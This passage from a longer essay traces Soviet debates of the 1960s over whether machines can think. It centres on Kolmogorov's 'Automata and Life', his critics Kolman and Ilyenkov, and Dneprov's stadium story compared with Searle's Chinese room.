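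This ridicule would have had some force with a Soviet audience, because a materialist could not accept Hegel's idea of reason existing apart from any thinking person. But Golovin needed only the official doctrine of matter and mind, in which quantity passes into quality, to make his case without thoughts in the air. No cell in Zarubin's brain understands Russian, so by his own reasoning Zarubin does not understand it either. He avoids this conclusion by calling thought a higher form of the motion of *living* matter, but that definition rules out machine thought with or without the stadium experiment.

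The Polish writer Stanisław Lem made a similar point in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), observing that nobody in the stadium knew what the sentence meant because the system as a whole had translated it. That does not make it likely that the stadium understood anything. The Georgetown program of 1954 produced correct sentences without understanding their subject, and one sentence is a very weak test of understanding. Turing's interrogator would have exposed the stadium with a question about sonnets. The story is a good reason to deny that translation by rule is thinking, but it has little bearing on a machine that could converse competently at length.

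Dneprov also had Zarubin say that, according to Turing, one has to become a machine to find out whether machines can think. Turing mentioned this idea only as the extreme form of an objection he rejected. By the same standard, he wrote, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man, and to avoid endless argument people keep to the polite convention that everyone thinks. Before the session starts, Golovin makes almost the same point, that people have merely agreed, out of politeness, that they can all think. So Dneprov seems to have known Turing's paper, but he gave Turing's answer to the character who loses the debate. Besides, each delegate had become only one switch in the machine, so none of them could report what the machine as a whole understood.

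### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle published a thought experiment that closely resembles Dneprov's. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room. People outside pass in cards with Chinese characters, and the man uses a rule book in his own language to find which characters to pass back. To the people outside, the answers seem to come from someone who knows Chinese. As Коломийцев explains, Searle concluded that the room could pass Turing's test without any understanding, because a program handles only the form of symbols and form alone does not give them meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle was arguing against functionalism, the view that mental states depend on their causal role and not on what they are made of. Kolmogorov's 1961 criterion is a similar view, so Dneprov's story, from the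 same year, was aimed at the kind of view Kolmogorov put forward.

Searle's version is stronger in two respects. The man in his room carries on a conversation, which is the task Turing set, while the people in Dneprov's stadium translate one sentence. He also carries out the whole program alone. When critics objected that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the man does not, Searle answered that the man could memorize the rule book and work without the room, and that he would then be the whole system and still not understand a word. The critics replied that there might then be an understanding of Chinese in him that he could not report, and the dispute continues. Dneprov had no such answer to Golovin, since nobody in the stadium did more than a tiny part of the work.

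Few philosophers knew of the story until recently. The Russian philosopher A. L. Dobrokhotov recalled the plot, but not the author, in an interview with two colleagues, V. V. Vasilyev and D. B. Volkov. Egor Smirnov recognised it as Dneprov's. The Center for Consciousness Studies in Moscow posted an English translation in 2018, and the philosophy news site Daily Nous, in *Did a Story about a Computer Made of Humans*, asked whether Dneprov had anticipated Searle by 20 years. Dneprov does seem to have anticipated the central idea, that people can carry out a language program without understanding the language.

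### The argument from society

Kirtchik (2023), in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, finds that a wide range of Soviet authors, from orthodox Marxists to philosophers on the edge of official life, shared Dneprov's conclusion that imitating thought is not thinking. She identifies two main arguments for it. The first is that creative work differs in kind from mechanical work such as calculation. The second, which she considers more substantial, is that human thinking comes from the joint activity of countless generations and not from the chemistry of the brain. Evald Ilyenkov, an unorthodox Marxist, wrote in 1966 that Western cyberneticists had misconceived the problem of man and machine, which was really about relations between people, mediated by machines.

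Berg, Kolman and the science writer Viktor Pekelis argued similarly in the foreword to their 1968 collection. They held that people developed languages because they worked together and needed to exchange information, and that it makes no sense to speak of intelligence outside society. They also held that a machine carries out only the purposes people have built into it, even when it writes its own program. On this view, the imitation game tests the wrong thing. A machine that talked well would show how much its makers had put into it, but a judge could not tell from the conversation whether it took any part in the social life that produced the language.

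That objection is better than Zarubin's because it does not depend on what the machine's parts are like. But it seems to rule out fewer machines than the editors supposed. Children also get their language and most of their purposes from other people. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whose theory still dominated Soviet psychology in the 1960s, described a child's development as essentially social. If living and working among people is what produces thought, the argument counts against a computer that only receives programs, but not against a machine that could grow up among people.

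The editors also wrote that if science ever produced artificial organisms with something like a mind, there would hardly be any reason to call them machines. Kolmogorov argues against this kind of move in his lecture, the first article in the same book, where he says it is hardly intelligent to avoid an interesting question by restricting the meaning of a word.

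## Kolmogorov's "Automata and Life": thinking defined by what a system does

Kolmogorov objected to narrow definitions because his case for artificial thinking beings depended on a broad one. He wanted scientists to define life and thought by what a system does, whatever it is made of. Accepting that definition, he argued, meant accepting that people could in principle build something that lives and thinks. Few scientists of his standing had said this so plainly in public, and he had some trouble getting it into print.

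### From a handout to a magazine

Moscow University duplicated Kolmogorov's theses in March 1961, and he gave the lecture on 6 April. He had prepared it for the staff and postgraduates of the mechanics and mathematics faculty, but it became a public lecture. N. G. Rychkova, who worked in his laboratory, then wrote a popular account for the youth magazine *Tekhnika – molodezhi* (Technology for the Young). Kolmogorov vouched for its essentials but warned that some of the wording and some shades of meaning were hers.

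The account worried people before it appeared. Berg sent Kolmogorov an inquiry, and Pospelov and Fet later published the reply. In it Kolmogorov restated some of his theses in five points and took responsibility for the fuss, writing that it came from what he had actually claimed and that Rychkova's text contained nothing "criminal". He promised to defend the theses in more serious publications, which would take time to prepare. He had also agreed with the editors that they would listen to Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, if Keldysh considered it quite inadmissible to print a popular version first. Keldysh evidently did not stop them, since the magazine ran the account in October and November.

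Kolmogorov sent a copy of the reply to Lyapunov, Berg's deputy, with a note saying he had begun to doubt whether it was wise to include his fourth point, that the real successes of cybernetics were more modest than popular books suggested. He had thought the point through carefully but had meant it for discussion among cyberneticists, and he wanted Lyapunov's opinion. He seems to have worried that officials would find his views on the future of machines too bold, and also that the head of Soviet cybernetics would think he was too critical of the field's current achievements.

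He also told Berg that his ideas were not at all new and that many Soviet colleagues shared them. The young authors Borshchev, Rokhlin and Ul'in (1961), in *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics*, had taken the same side, and an American government translation of their text came out on 20 March, before Kolmogorov spoke. (The third author's name was Il'in. The translators misspelled it.)

Berg did not share Kolmogorov's ideas. He wrote in 1962 that machines do not think and never will, because only the living nerve cells of a human brain can. In the same year the weekly *Nedelya* printed a piece by Kolmogorov under the title "Artificial Intelligent Beings Are Possible". The 1963 collection *The Possible and the Impossible in Cybernetics* opened with Kolmogorov's theses and closed with an article by Berg. A 1968 collection edited by Berg and colleagues again put Kolmogorov first, followed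 directly by a rebuttal from Kolman. The editors wrote in their foreword that no cyberneticist or mathematician could yet prove that an artificial thinking being was possible.

### Life without protein

Kolmogorov began with Engels's definition of life as the mode of existence of protein bodies. He said it was progressive and correct so long as people knew only forms of life that had developed on Earth. He argued that biologists needed a more general definition now that space travel had made it possible to meet living beings with a different structure.

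Kolmogorov asked why a highly organised being should not take the form of a thin film, such as mould spread over rocks. He was making fun of the science fiction writer Ivan Yefremov, who believed that all perfect things resemble each other and concluded that intelligent aliens would have two eyes and a nose.

The argument works even if there is no life elsewhere. Suppose explorers found a rock covered in a film that fed, repaired itself, reproduced and solved problems. If we would call the film alive without a chemical analysis, then protein is only something that all our examples of life have in common, and not part of what we mean by "alive". Kolmogorov's wording also avoided criticizing Engels, whose definition was right for the facts available in the nineteenth century.

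### How to tell that something thinks

Thought is harder to define than life, because nobody can observe another person's thoughts directly. Kolmogorov admitted that scientists had no exact definitions of will, thought or emotion, but held that they could find definitions as strict as those of natural science. He said that anyone who denied this would have no defence against solipsism, the doctrine that a person can be certain only of their own mind.

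Kolmogorov did not spell out the reasoning, but it starts from the same fact as Turing's remark about the polite convention that everyone thinks. We are sure that other people think, although we never feel what they feel, so something we can observe must count as evidence.

Kolmogorov named three ways to learn about the inner life of an animal or a person: studying its behaviour in detail, studying the structure of its brain, and sometimes relying on sympathetic understanding. People who know nothing about conditioned reflexes can still tell what a cat or a dog wants. This is harder with a bird or a fish, and sympathy would not help at all with mould from another planet.

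To show what would be left, Kolmogorov imagined an observer who watched human society as we watch an anthill, without any feeling for what people think or suffer. The observer might soon work out the purpose of railway timetables, since people who lose their timetables miss their trains. He would have more trouble understanding a crowd that gathers in the evening, sits quietly while a few people on a platform make disorderly movements, and then goes home without discussing anything. A young mathematician had suggested another case, in which people receive bottles of a liquid and then begin to gesticulate senselessly. The observer might wonder whether this was a breakdown in the machine or a pause in its work.

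Despite the jokes, Kolmogorov was setting scientists the task of learning to describe the mechanism that produces behaviour purely in terms of that behaviour, and to tell the different kinds of activity apart. He presented this as a continuation of the work of Pavlov, the first in the country to show that one could study behaviour and the brain without guessing about subjective experience. Invoking Pavlov was clever, because critics of cybernetics had claimed him for themselves ten years earlier.

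Kolmogorov's criterion of intelligent conversation about science or literature was only an example of what a functional definition of thought might look like. It is demanding, and neither the Georgetown translation program nor the delegates in Dneprov's stadium come near meeting it. But it is at best a sufficient sign of thought. Kolmogorov objected to Turing's game because a thinking being need not resemble us, and the same objection applies to his own example, since intelligent mould might have nothing to say about novels. His puzzled observer of human society suggests that he knew he needed something more general, which he did not yet have.

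The argument from solipsism is also incomplete, because it shows that some observable facts must count as evidence of thought but not that behaviour is enough. I may credit my neighbour with thoughts partly because he talks sensibly, and partly because he has a body like mine and grew up as I did. A talking machine would lack that body and upbringing, and Kolman's reply relied heavily on this difference.

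An undated outline among Kolmogorov's papers, headed "Towards the Foundations of Cybernetics", gives a better idea of how he would have built a functional account of life. It arranges organised systems by what they can do:

- Some merely keep their form. A crystal lattice does this statistically, and a storm or a whirlwind does it while matter and energy pass through it.
- Systems that grow, develop and reproduce come next. Chemistry appears only here, as the chemical basis of life.
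- Others have organs that store and process information. These range from a fixed program, through feedback, to a system that models the outside world, discovers regularities in it and makes forecasts.
- Finally, systems improve or produce new kinds of system. Kolmogorov listed Darwin's variation and selection, Pavlov's learning by trial, and self-programming, and ended with "artificial living beings".

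Organisms and machines sit on the same ladder, and a system's place on it depends on its abilities.

### Why a finite being can be copied in principle

Kolmogorov then argued that a machine could have the abilities of a person because a human being is a material system of finite complexity and quite limited perfection, and can therefore be imitated. If a person has finitely many parts that can affect his behaviour, and each can be in finitely many distinguishable states, then a finite description exists of how he will respond to anything. Something else could behave according to the same description, and if thinking consists in doing certain things, it would think too.

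Kolmogorov saw no serious obstacle in a digital computer working in separate steps. He noted that a system of very many elements, each of which only does arithmetic, can acquire qualitatively new properties. This was the official law of quantity and quality, which Yaroshevsky and Materialist had used against cybernetics and Kolmogorov now used to support the possibility of thinking machines. Because a finite number can still be too large to handle in practice, he also sorted numbers into classes.

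He then argued that materialism offers no sound argument in principle against artificial living and thinking beings. Accepting that they were possible, he said, was simply the modern form of the doctrine that life arose naturally and that consciousness has a material basis. This doctrine was probably the premise that Soviet opponents found hardest to reject. They all agreed that lifeless matter had organised itself into living things, some of which had come to think. They could deny that people would ever repeat this, but they had to explain why people could not design something that had arisen without a designer.

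In the printed theses, Kolmogorov argued that if one defines life and thought in a purely functional way, one has to admit that creating them artificially is fully feasible in principle. A reader who rejects functional definitions can therefore agree with everything else. Kolmogorov also claimed only that it was possible. He said that the technology of the time could not create highly organised living beings, and that even if it could, it would be at least debatable whether the work was worth doing. But he objected to ruling out the possibility in advance, and he thought that assertions that an objective description of consciousness was impossible had become a brake on science.

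### The argument from unsolvable problems

Some mathematicians thought that a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 showed that machines cannot think. The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of a fixed list of axioms and exact rules for deriving statements from them. Any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic also contains statements that it can neither prove nor refute. A computer that derives statements by fixed rules behaves like such a system, so there are questions with definite answers that it will never settle. In the version of the argument that Kolmogorov described, the machine works out the consequences of the system, but only human thought can find the right answers to the remaining questions. Kolman had drawn a similar conclusion from unsolvable problems in 1955.

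Kolmogorov replied that this argument could just as easily prove that people cannot think. It assumes that a thinker must be able to answer any question correctly, even one that nobody has stated formally, and carry out formal calculations of any length. No mathematician can answer every question or do a calculation with more steps than there are seconds in his life. Kolmogorov added that we have no grounds for picturing a person as an infinitely complex organism containing an infinite quantity of truths.

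Kolmogorov joked that people could be believed able to carry on any mathematical algorithm without end only if humanity settled the stars, organised its calculations across infinite space, and handed them down as an inheritance. Turing had given a similar reply, but Kolmogorov went further by giving a reason to expect limits in people as well as in machines, which is that a person is finite.

The English philosopher John Lucas published a more careful version of the argument, also in 1961. Gödel's method produces, for each system, a sentence that means, in effect, "this system cannot prove me". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence, so the sentence is true. Lucas concluded that, for every machine, a human mathematician can see the truth of a sentence that the machine cannot prove.

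Kolmogorov does not mention this version in his reply, but the reply points to its weakness, which is that the mathematician knows the sentence is true only if he knows the system is consistent. People have been wrong about consistency even with short lists of axioms. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built a system in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction. A machine that matched a person's abilities would presumably have an enormous number of rules, and a finite mathematician who tried to check whether they were consistent might well fail. He would then, like the machine, have a question he could not settle.

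Gödel's theorem therefore does not separate people from machines, but it also gives no reason to believe that machines can think. Kolmogorov said only that the argument had hardly any bearing on the real question.

### What cybernetics had actually achieved

Kolmogorov warned against exaggeration, saying that descriptions of "self-learning" automata, and of automata that compose music or write verse, sometimes started from an extremely simplified idea of human mental activity. Machine music was his main example. He also told of a speaker at the Moscow House of Writers who had announced a new kind of medicine, created by specialists in automatic regulation. According to this speaker, the most important thing in medicine was the cyclic processes in the body, which differential equations describe exactly, so medical training belonged in engineering colleges and mathematics departments. Kolmogorov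 allowed that such specialists might help with particular problems, but only after they had learned some medicine, one of the oldest sciences.

Kolmogorov thought that cyberneticists had so far studied mental life only at its extremes. Their mathematical theory of learning dealt with very simple schemes and was only a first step even towards understanding conditioned reflexes. They had also done well with formal logic, which suits computers. Hardly anyone had studied the activity between these extremes, which includes almost everything a person does.

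He gave language a special place because it belongs to this middle region. Everyone knows what a grammatical sentence is, but nobody could yet fully convey this knowledge to a machine. He thought faultless machine translation might be possible only from Latin and into Latin, because its rules are sufficiently complete and unambiguous. He was much more cautious about translation than Kitov. It follows that a machine able to discuss contemporary literature was a very distant prospect in 1961, and nobody was close to meeting his criterion.

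To make progress, Kolmogorov proposed studying how words became signals long before anyone reasoned in concepts. Formal logic is a late achievement, he said, and people apparently first understood clearly in ancient Greece that a word can stand for a concept as well as an immediate image. Before that, one word had led to another as people tried to capture the stream of images passing through their minds. Kolmogorov thought that tracing how early logic grew out of this would be extremely rewarding for mathematicians. He also hoped to learn how a mathematician works on a problem, from a first guess of unknown origin to a rough plan and only then to formal reasoning.

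### Kolman's reply

Kolman subtitled his rebuttal "Once More on a Sense of Proportion" and declared in its heading that a machine cannot live and mould cannot think. He had defended cybernetics when doing so was dangerous, and he still considered it one of the most progressive sciences. But he thought enthusiasts were repeating the mistake La Mettrie had made in the eighteenth century.

Kolman agreed with La Mettrie that nothing happens in a mind without something happening in a body, but thought La Mettrie was wrong to conclude that the mind is only a mechanism and that man differs from a machine only in degree. Kolman cited against him the official law that quantity passes into quality by a jump, which leaves physical and chemical laws only a subordinate role in living things. Cybernetics studies the quantitative side of control, including its order and structure, so its practitioners are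 tempted to overlook the difference in quality.

This does not answer Kolmogorov, who had himself said that large systems acquire qualitatively new properties. The two men disagreed about which systems can do so, and a general law that such changes occur does not settle that. Kolman needed the further premise that only organic matter can acquire the properties in question. Here he cited Lenin, who had written that sensation in its clearly expressed form belongs only to the higher, organic forms of matter. That was true of every case known to Lenin, but Engels's definition of life had also been true of every known case, and Kolman was prepared to give up that definition.

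Kolman also accused the enthusiasts of forgetting history. Human beings are a product of natural evolution, he argued, while machines are a product of human social labour. Humans are made of organic cells and machines of valves and transistors, and the times they took to develop are not comparable. For this reason, Kolman wrote, it is wrong to erase the line between the natural and the artificial.

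The facts are correct, but it is not obvious that they matter. Water made in a flask is the same substance as any other water, despite its different history. The case of abilities is less clear, because people learn to speak and reason through long contact with the world and each other, and perhaps these abilities cannot be acquired any other way. That would be an obstacle to building a thinking machine. But if someone built a machine that did everything a thinker does, its lack of a history would be no reason to deny that it thinks. Kolmogorov also asked whether machines might reproduce and evolve, in which case they would acquire a history of their own.

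Kolman was most confident when arguing about definitions. He granted that it was narrow-minded to define a machine so that it could not reproduce, but denied that one may stretch a definition at will. Dogs and chairs, he noted, are both "four-legged". He complained that some Western sociologists had defined away the class struggle by calling both workers and capitalists "producers". He also warned that if one calls the whole universe a clock, somebody will ask who made it.

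A definition can group things by a trivial resemblance, but whether a shared function is trivial depends on what we want to explain. Having four legs explains almost nothing about dogs or chairs, while the ability to take in a question, connect it with what one knows and give a sensible answer is a large part of what people want to explain about thought.

Kolman's treatment of life shows how hard his position is to maintain. He agreed that one probably cannot define life by its chemistry, and that the definition has to rest on functions such as growth, self-reproduction and, above all, the self-regulated exchange of matter and energy with the surroundings. He thought people might soon build devices that model these functions, but insisted that the devices would not be alive.

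He could defend this by separating a model of a function from the function itself. The distinction holds in some cases, since a computer can calculate the course of a storm without producing rain, or calculate digestion without digesting anything. But a device that actually built copies of itself would be reproducing, not modelling reproduction, and a computer that models a person doing a sum does the sum. The dispute seems to depend on whether conversation about science is more like the storm or the sum. That is uncertain, and neither Kolmogorov nor Kolman argued it out.

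Kolman came nearest to it when he wrote that machines will only ever carry out physical actions, and that a person will always stand by the machine's cradle and alone interpret those actions as ideas. This is right for a calculator, since the lit-up digits are a sum only to the people who use it. But the activity of nerve cells is also physical, and nobody stands beside the brain to interpret it. If a brain can supply its own interpretation, Kolman had to explain what prevents a sufficiently complex machine from doing so too. His official definitions did little to answer this. One described thought as an indirect, abstract and generalised reflection of objective reality, which leaves room for machines, while the other called it a higher product of the brain, which excludes them by definition.

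Kolman argued better against the idea of intelligent mould. He wrote that the French astronomer Laplace had suggested signalling to the Martians with a huge illuminated diagram of Pythagoras' theorem on the plains of Siberia. But beings in the Andromeda nebula might be liquid and live in liquid. They might have no geometry based on measurement and no arithmetic like ours, in which case they would not understand any mathematical signal. Scholars had succeeded with ancient Mayan writing, he argued, only because the Maya had shared our environment and therefore many of our concepts. He asked what grounds we have for attributing thoughts, feelings or a sense of beauty to a being completely unlike us, and compared doing so to saying that opposite electric charges are in love.

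The question about grounds is fair, because Kolmogorov's lecture lacks a general criterion, but the remark about electric charges is not. Kolman claimed that anyone who follows Kolmogorov's path must end in panpsychism, the belief that all matter has a mind, but a functional definition excludes whatever lacks the function. Electric charges attract and repel each other and do nothing else that resembles a feeling.

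Towards the end of his discussion of machines, Kolman conceded a good deal. He held that a vast area of the brain's work resists formal description and so cannot be transferred to a machine. But he did not dispute that people might some day describe perceptions, emotions and character formally, and that no fundamental obstacle would then remain. He asked only that everyone treat this as a hypothesis far from reality. He also expected nothing for a long time from machines built partly of protein or living cells, and said that they would differ fundamentally from computers if they were ever built. Kolmogorov, who also warned against exaggeration, could have agreed with much of this. In their foreword to the same book, Berg, Kolman and Pekelis gave a reason to be cautious about denying what machines could do. They recalled that the French physiologist Paul Cossa had declared in 1955 that a machine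 could not learn or pass from the concrete to the abstract, and judged that most of his claims had since lost their basis.

### Machines that wear out

The biologist K. Trincher, whose article follows Kolman's in the 1968 collection, thought thermodynamics could supply the missing barrier between organisms and machines. By the second law, the energy available for work in an isolated system gradually turns into heat. Trincher added that a machine destroys its own structure, including the parts that hold its program, by working, and cannot get a new program from its disordered surroundings. Living nature, by contrast, maintains itself and even becomes more complex. He concluded that a machine can model a living system closely for a time, but never completely.

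Trincher's comparison is uneven because it sets a single machine against a whole community of plants, herbivores and carnivores. A single animal also wears out and dies. A machine supplied with energy and materials is not an isolated system. Organisms also suffer damage to their hereditary instructions, but their lineages survive through repair, copying and selection. A population of self-copying automata, such as von Neumann had imagined, could in principle survive in the same way.

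### Ilyenkov's objection

Ilyenkov argued that because thought comes from social life, a brain by itself does not think any more than a computer does, and even a perfect copy of a brain would not think if it had never lived among people. This is a stronger claim than Kolman's, since it does not depend on what the copy is made of. But it conflicts with Kolmogorov's criterion less than it seems to, because Ilyenkov was explaining how thought comes about, while Kolmogorov proposed a way to recognise it. A system that could discuss contemporary literature sensibly would have to know a great deal about readers, writers and their lives, and it could only have learned this from people. If Ilyenkov was right, any such system would have shared in social life in some way, and the criterion would still correctly identify it as thinking.

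### "Materialism is wonderful!"

Kolmogorov suspected that much of the resistance came from wounded pride. In the last part of the lecture, headed "Materialism is wonderful!", he discussed why people disliked the idea that man is a material system of finite complexity. They found it degrading, he said, and even those who accepted it could not reconcile themselves to it. They were repelled and frightened by the thought that science might one day understand a person completely, "encode" him and send him by telegraph to another place.

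He answered that such feelings arise only from half-knowledge. His fifth thesis stated that progress in understanding the brain, or in modelling its highest achievements, cannot take anything away from the value and beauty of what people create. In the lecture he added that our structure may be comprehensible and still contain unlimited possibilities. By calling the same being finite and unlimited, he presumably meant that a finite set of rules can yield endlessly varied results, as the rules of arithmetic do, and that each person can draw on the culture others have accumulated.

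None of this is evidence that a machine can think, and a critic such as Kolman, who was not afraid of machines, could ignore it. But Kolmogorov used materialism differently from the official philosophers, who had generally invoked it to argue against explaining the higher forms of matter by the lower. He thought a materialist should welcome such explanations and take great satisfaction that human beings could create such complex and wonderful things, when not so long ago they had found simple arithmetic lofty and incomprehensible.

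## Is the brain too complex to copy? Kolmogorov on size and discreteness

One can accept Kolmogorov's claim that a human being is finite and still doubt that a digital machine could ever match a brain. Sceptics pointed out that the brain has an enormous number of cells, that it works continuously while a computer works in discrete steps, and that chance affects what the brain does. Kolmogorov answered these objections in "Automata and Life". He dealt quickly with continuity and chance but spent longer on size, because he first had to define "too many".

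### Smooth lines from separate steps

A discrete device, as Kolmogorov described it, consists of many elements and works in separate steps. Each element can be in only a few states, and its next state depends on the previous states of comparatively few other elements. The state of a continuous device varies smoothly, like the angle of a car's steering wheel. By 1961 mathematicians had a much better theory of discrete devices, and some people concluded that cybernetics should study only those, but Kolmogorov thought this too narrow because all living things and many machines contain continuous parts.

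In Berg and colleagues' translation of the lecture, his main example was sport. A triple jumper or pole vaulter has to plan the movement in advance as a continuous whole. Kolmogorov told the mathematicians that a slalom racer's path is even an analytic curve, one so smooth that any short stretch determines the rest. It seems odd that a brain whose cells either fire or rest could have such a curve in mind.

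Kolmogorov did not regard this as a radical objection. He thought the brain most likely produces its intuition of a continuous line with a discrete mechanism, although he did not say how. A parabola illustrates one possible way. It has infinitely many points, but three numbers determine it, and a computer that stores them can calculate any point as accurately as the task requires.

Continuous quantities in a body also carry less detail than they appear to, because random disturbances blur them. If the disturbance is about one part in a thousand, ten binary digits are enough to record the quantity, since they distinguish 1,024 levels. Some systems magnify tiny differences, so a digital copy of a particular brain might drift away from the original. But the original would probably also behave differently if it could live through the same day twice. This drift matters for predicting one person's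 future, but much less for building a being that thinks as well as a person.

Kolmogorov later took a similar view of physics, in a text that Alexandrov (2013) quotes in *Математика. Кибернетика. Информатика*. Physicists describe the flow of heat by the equation

∂*u*/∂*t* = *K*(∂²*u*/∂*x*² + ∂²*u*/∂*y*² + ∂²*u*/∂*z*²),

where *u* is the temperature, *t* is time and *K* depends on the material. The equation treats the material as perfectly continuous. To use it on a computer, one replaces the material with a grid of points and time with a series of beats. Along a rod, for example, the new temperature of a point is *u* + *K*(left neighbour + right neighbour − 2*u*). With *K* = ¼, a hot point at 100 degrees in a rod that is otherwise at 0 cools to 50 after one beat, and its two neighbours rise to 25.

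Mathematicians usually treat this arithmetic as an approximation to the "exact" equation. Kolmogorov replied that the equation is no closer to real heat flow than the arithmetic is. He expected that, as computers developed, scientists would often skip the continuous stage and go straight to a discrete model. He suggested that mathematicians had preferred continuous models because our consciousness easily handles ideas of endless sequences and smooth surfaces. If that is right, the skier's smooth line reflects how people picture movement and is not evidence that the mechanism behind the picture is smooth.

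Wiener thought the brain's chief advantage over computers was its ability to work with vaguely outlined notions. Ashmarin, in *Дискретность и континуальность*, quotes him as saying that this lets the brain take in poems, novels and pictures that a computer would have to reject as shapeless. Wiener limited his remark to the computers of his time. Working with vague notions may not require a continuous mechanism, since a machine can store a number for how well a word fits an object and calculate with it.

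Kolmogorov concluded that living organisms control themselves through a complex mix of discrete and continuous mechanisms, some following fixed rules and others acting with certain probabilities. He held that the discrete mechanisms play the leading part, and that nobody had a sound argument that they were fundamentally more limited than continuous ones. He offered little evidence for their leading role, but his colleagues had some. Neurons either fire or do not, and Lyapunov had pointed out that the molecules of heredity store information in discrete form.

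### Chance

Sceptics could also say that a computer follows its program exactly, while the result in a given part of the brain often depends on chance. Kolmogorov agreed about the brain, but added that the same was, unfortunately, often true of computers. He saw no reason in principle why one could not deliberately build chance into an automaton.

The usual method was to prepare a long tape of random numbers for the program to read whenever it needed a chance event. Kolmogorov called this somewhat primitive, because a tape used over and over eventually stops being random. Suppose that two simulated nerve cells each fire when the next number on the tape is even. If both read the same stretch of tape, they will always fire together, and a researcher may take this for cooperation. A program that learns by trial and error will make its "random" trials in the same order on every run. For such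 reasons Kolmogorov recommended great caution, but he thought that chance could be simulated in any case.

A machine can also get randomness from an outside source. Since 1957 the British government had picked its Premium Bond winners with a machine called ERNIE, which generated random numbers from electrical noise in neon tubes. If the brain depends on random disturbances, its source of randomness is no better than ERNIE's.

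A few years later, Kolmogorov took up the question of what makes a tape random. In *Три подхода к определению понятия «количество информации»* (1965), he added an approach based on the theory of algorithms to the existing ways of measuring information. As Vereshchagin, Uspensky and Shen (2012) explain in *Колмогоровская сложность и алгоритмическая случайность*, the complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Alexandrov illustrates this with strings of twenty binary digits. A fair coin is equally likely to produce 10001011101111010000 and twenty zeros, but only the first looks random. Kolmogorov's explanation was that only the twenty zeros have a short description.

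Semenov and Muchnik, in *40 Years of the Origin of Kolmogorov Randomness Theory*, trace this theory to an article about the foundations of probability rather than to the 1961 lecture, though the lecture was concerned with what one can write down. In the article Kolmogorov observed that the modern axioms had been so successful that many researchers had come to see the justification for applying probability in practice as secondary.

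### How much of the brain does thought need?

Kolmogorov answered the argument from size, which holds that a machine would need an impossible number of elements to imitate a brain with billions of nerve cells. He replied that mental activity belongs to large groups of cells, not to separate ones. Nobody can imagine, he said, that a mathematical theorem "sits" in a single nerve cell, or even in a definite number of them. He suggested looking at how much information conscious thought handles, which is surprisingly little.

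Kolmogorov returned to the example of the slalom racer, who he said processes considerably more information in ten seconds on the course than a mathematician does in forty seconds of intense thought. He called the example somewhat paradoxical, since most people would consider mathematics the more demanding activity. He thought conscious life is arranged in some very peculiar way, but that once scientists have worked out its laws, they will need far fewer elements to model it than to model the whole brain.

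Consciousness handles a modest amount of information in a lifetime. A person who lives for 70 years and sleeps eight hours a night is awake for about 1.5 billion seconds. If consciousness handled ten bits a second, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would handle about 15 billion bits in a lifetime, which matches John Young's estimate of the number of nerve cells.

But a low rate does not prove that the mechanism behind it is small. A mathematician who has one idea in forty seconds may be drawing on thirty years of learning and a great deal of unconscious searching and sorting. The skier handles so much information because he has to see the slope and keep his balance, and people also see and recognise things while they talk about literature. If a thinking being needs these abilities too, a model of the conscious part alone will not be enough. Kolmogorov expected the number of elements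 to be smaller, which was a reasonable guess, but the comparison with the skier does not establish it.

### Small, medium and large numbers

Kolmogorov then asked how much information it takes to produce something qualitatively new, such as life or consciousness. To discuss this he divided numbers into classes by what one can do with them in practice:

- A number is small if one can go through every circuit with that many simple elements, or write out every logical function of that many variables.
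- It is medium if one cannot go through all the circuits but can go through the elements themselves or, with slightly more trouble, find a notation for any system that contains them.
- It is large if one cannot go through the elements, but can only set up a system of names for them.

He also mentioned a class of super-large numbers, for which even names are impossible in practice, and said he would not need them.

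His example for the small numbers was a lamp with three switches, each of which can point left or right. The switches have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 joint positions. An electrician can wire the lamp to be on or off in each position independently, which allows 2⁸ = 256 arrangements. Each arrangement is a logical function of three variables. In general, *n* switches have 2ⁿ positions and 2^(2ⁿ) functions, and the number of functions grows extremely fast. The last column below shows how long a person would need to go through them all at one per second, without stopping.

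| Switches | Positions | Functions | Time to write them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 | about 4 minutes |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | about 18 hours |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 | about 136 years |

Kolmogorov left the case of three switches to his readers as an exercise. He remarked that they would do it easily, which shows that three is a small number, but five is already too large to count as small.

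Kolmogorov illustrated a medium number with a hall of a thousand people. One guest could shake hands with everyone there, but could not go through every possible group of people in the hall, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups, a number with 302 digits.

With a large number, such as 10¹⁰⁰, even the single round of handshakes is impossible. Anyone can name one of 10¹⁰⁰ objects by writing down a hundred digits, which takes a minute or two. But nobody will ever list them all, since the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

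Machines work faster than people and are less likely to lose their place, so Kolmogorov gave them higher figures:

| Class | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 10 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| Large | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10^(10¹⁰) |

Kolmogorov himself said that these figures hold only to within an order of magnitude. The figure of 10 for machines, taken literally, does not fit his definition, because ten variables have 2¹⁰²⁴ logical functions, a number with 309 digits. Five variables, with about four billion functions, is closer to what a machine can manage. The entry for large numbers is easier to justify, because a machine that can go through 10¹⁰ items can read a name 10¹⁰ digits long, and there are 10^(10¹⁰) such names.

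The exact values matter less than the gaps between the rows. A thousand is medium for both a person and a machine, and 10¹⁰⁰ is large for both. Faster machines move the boundaries between the classes only a little. Computers have improved since 1961 and can now go through far more than 10¹⁰ items, but they still cannot write out all the logical functions of ten variables.

Kolmogorov considered the memory of living beings and machines to be a matter of medium numbers, which gives the best reply to the argument from size. Young's figure of 15 billion nerve cells is almost exactly the medium number for machines in Kolmogorov's table. There are perhaps several thousand times as many connections between the cells, but even that number is far below 10¹⁰⁰. The number of *possible* brains that could be made by connecting so many cells differently is certainly large, but a builder copying a brain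 has to record only one of them.

The right arrangement still has to be found. A builder who cannot examine a real brain in full detail and has no theory of how it works can hardly hope to find it by trying the possibilities one after another. A full search is evidently not the only way, since evolution found working brains by keeping what worked and varying it. But size in itself is a much more serious obstacle to discovering a mind by trial than to storing the description of one.

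### Limits without infinity

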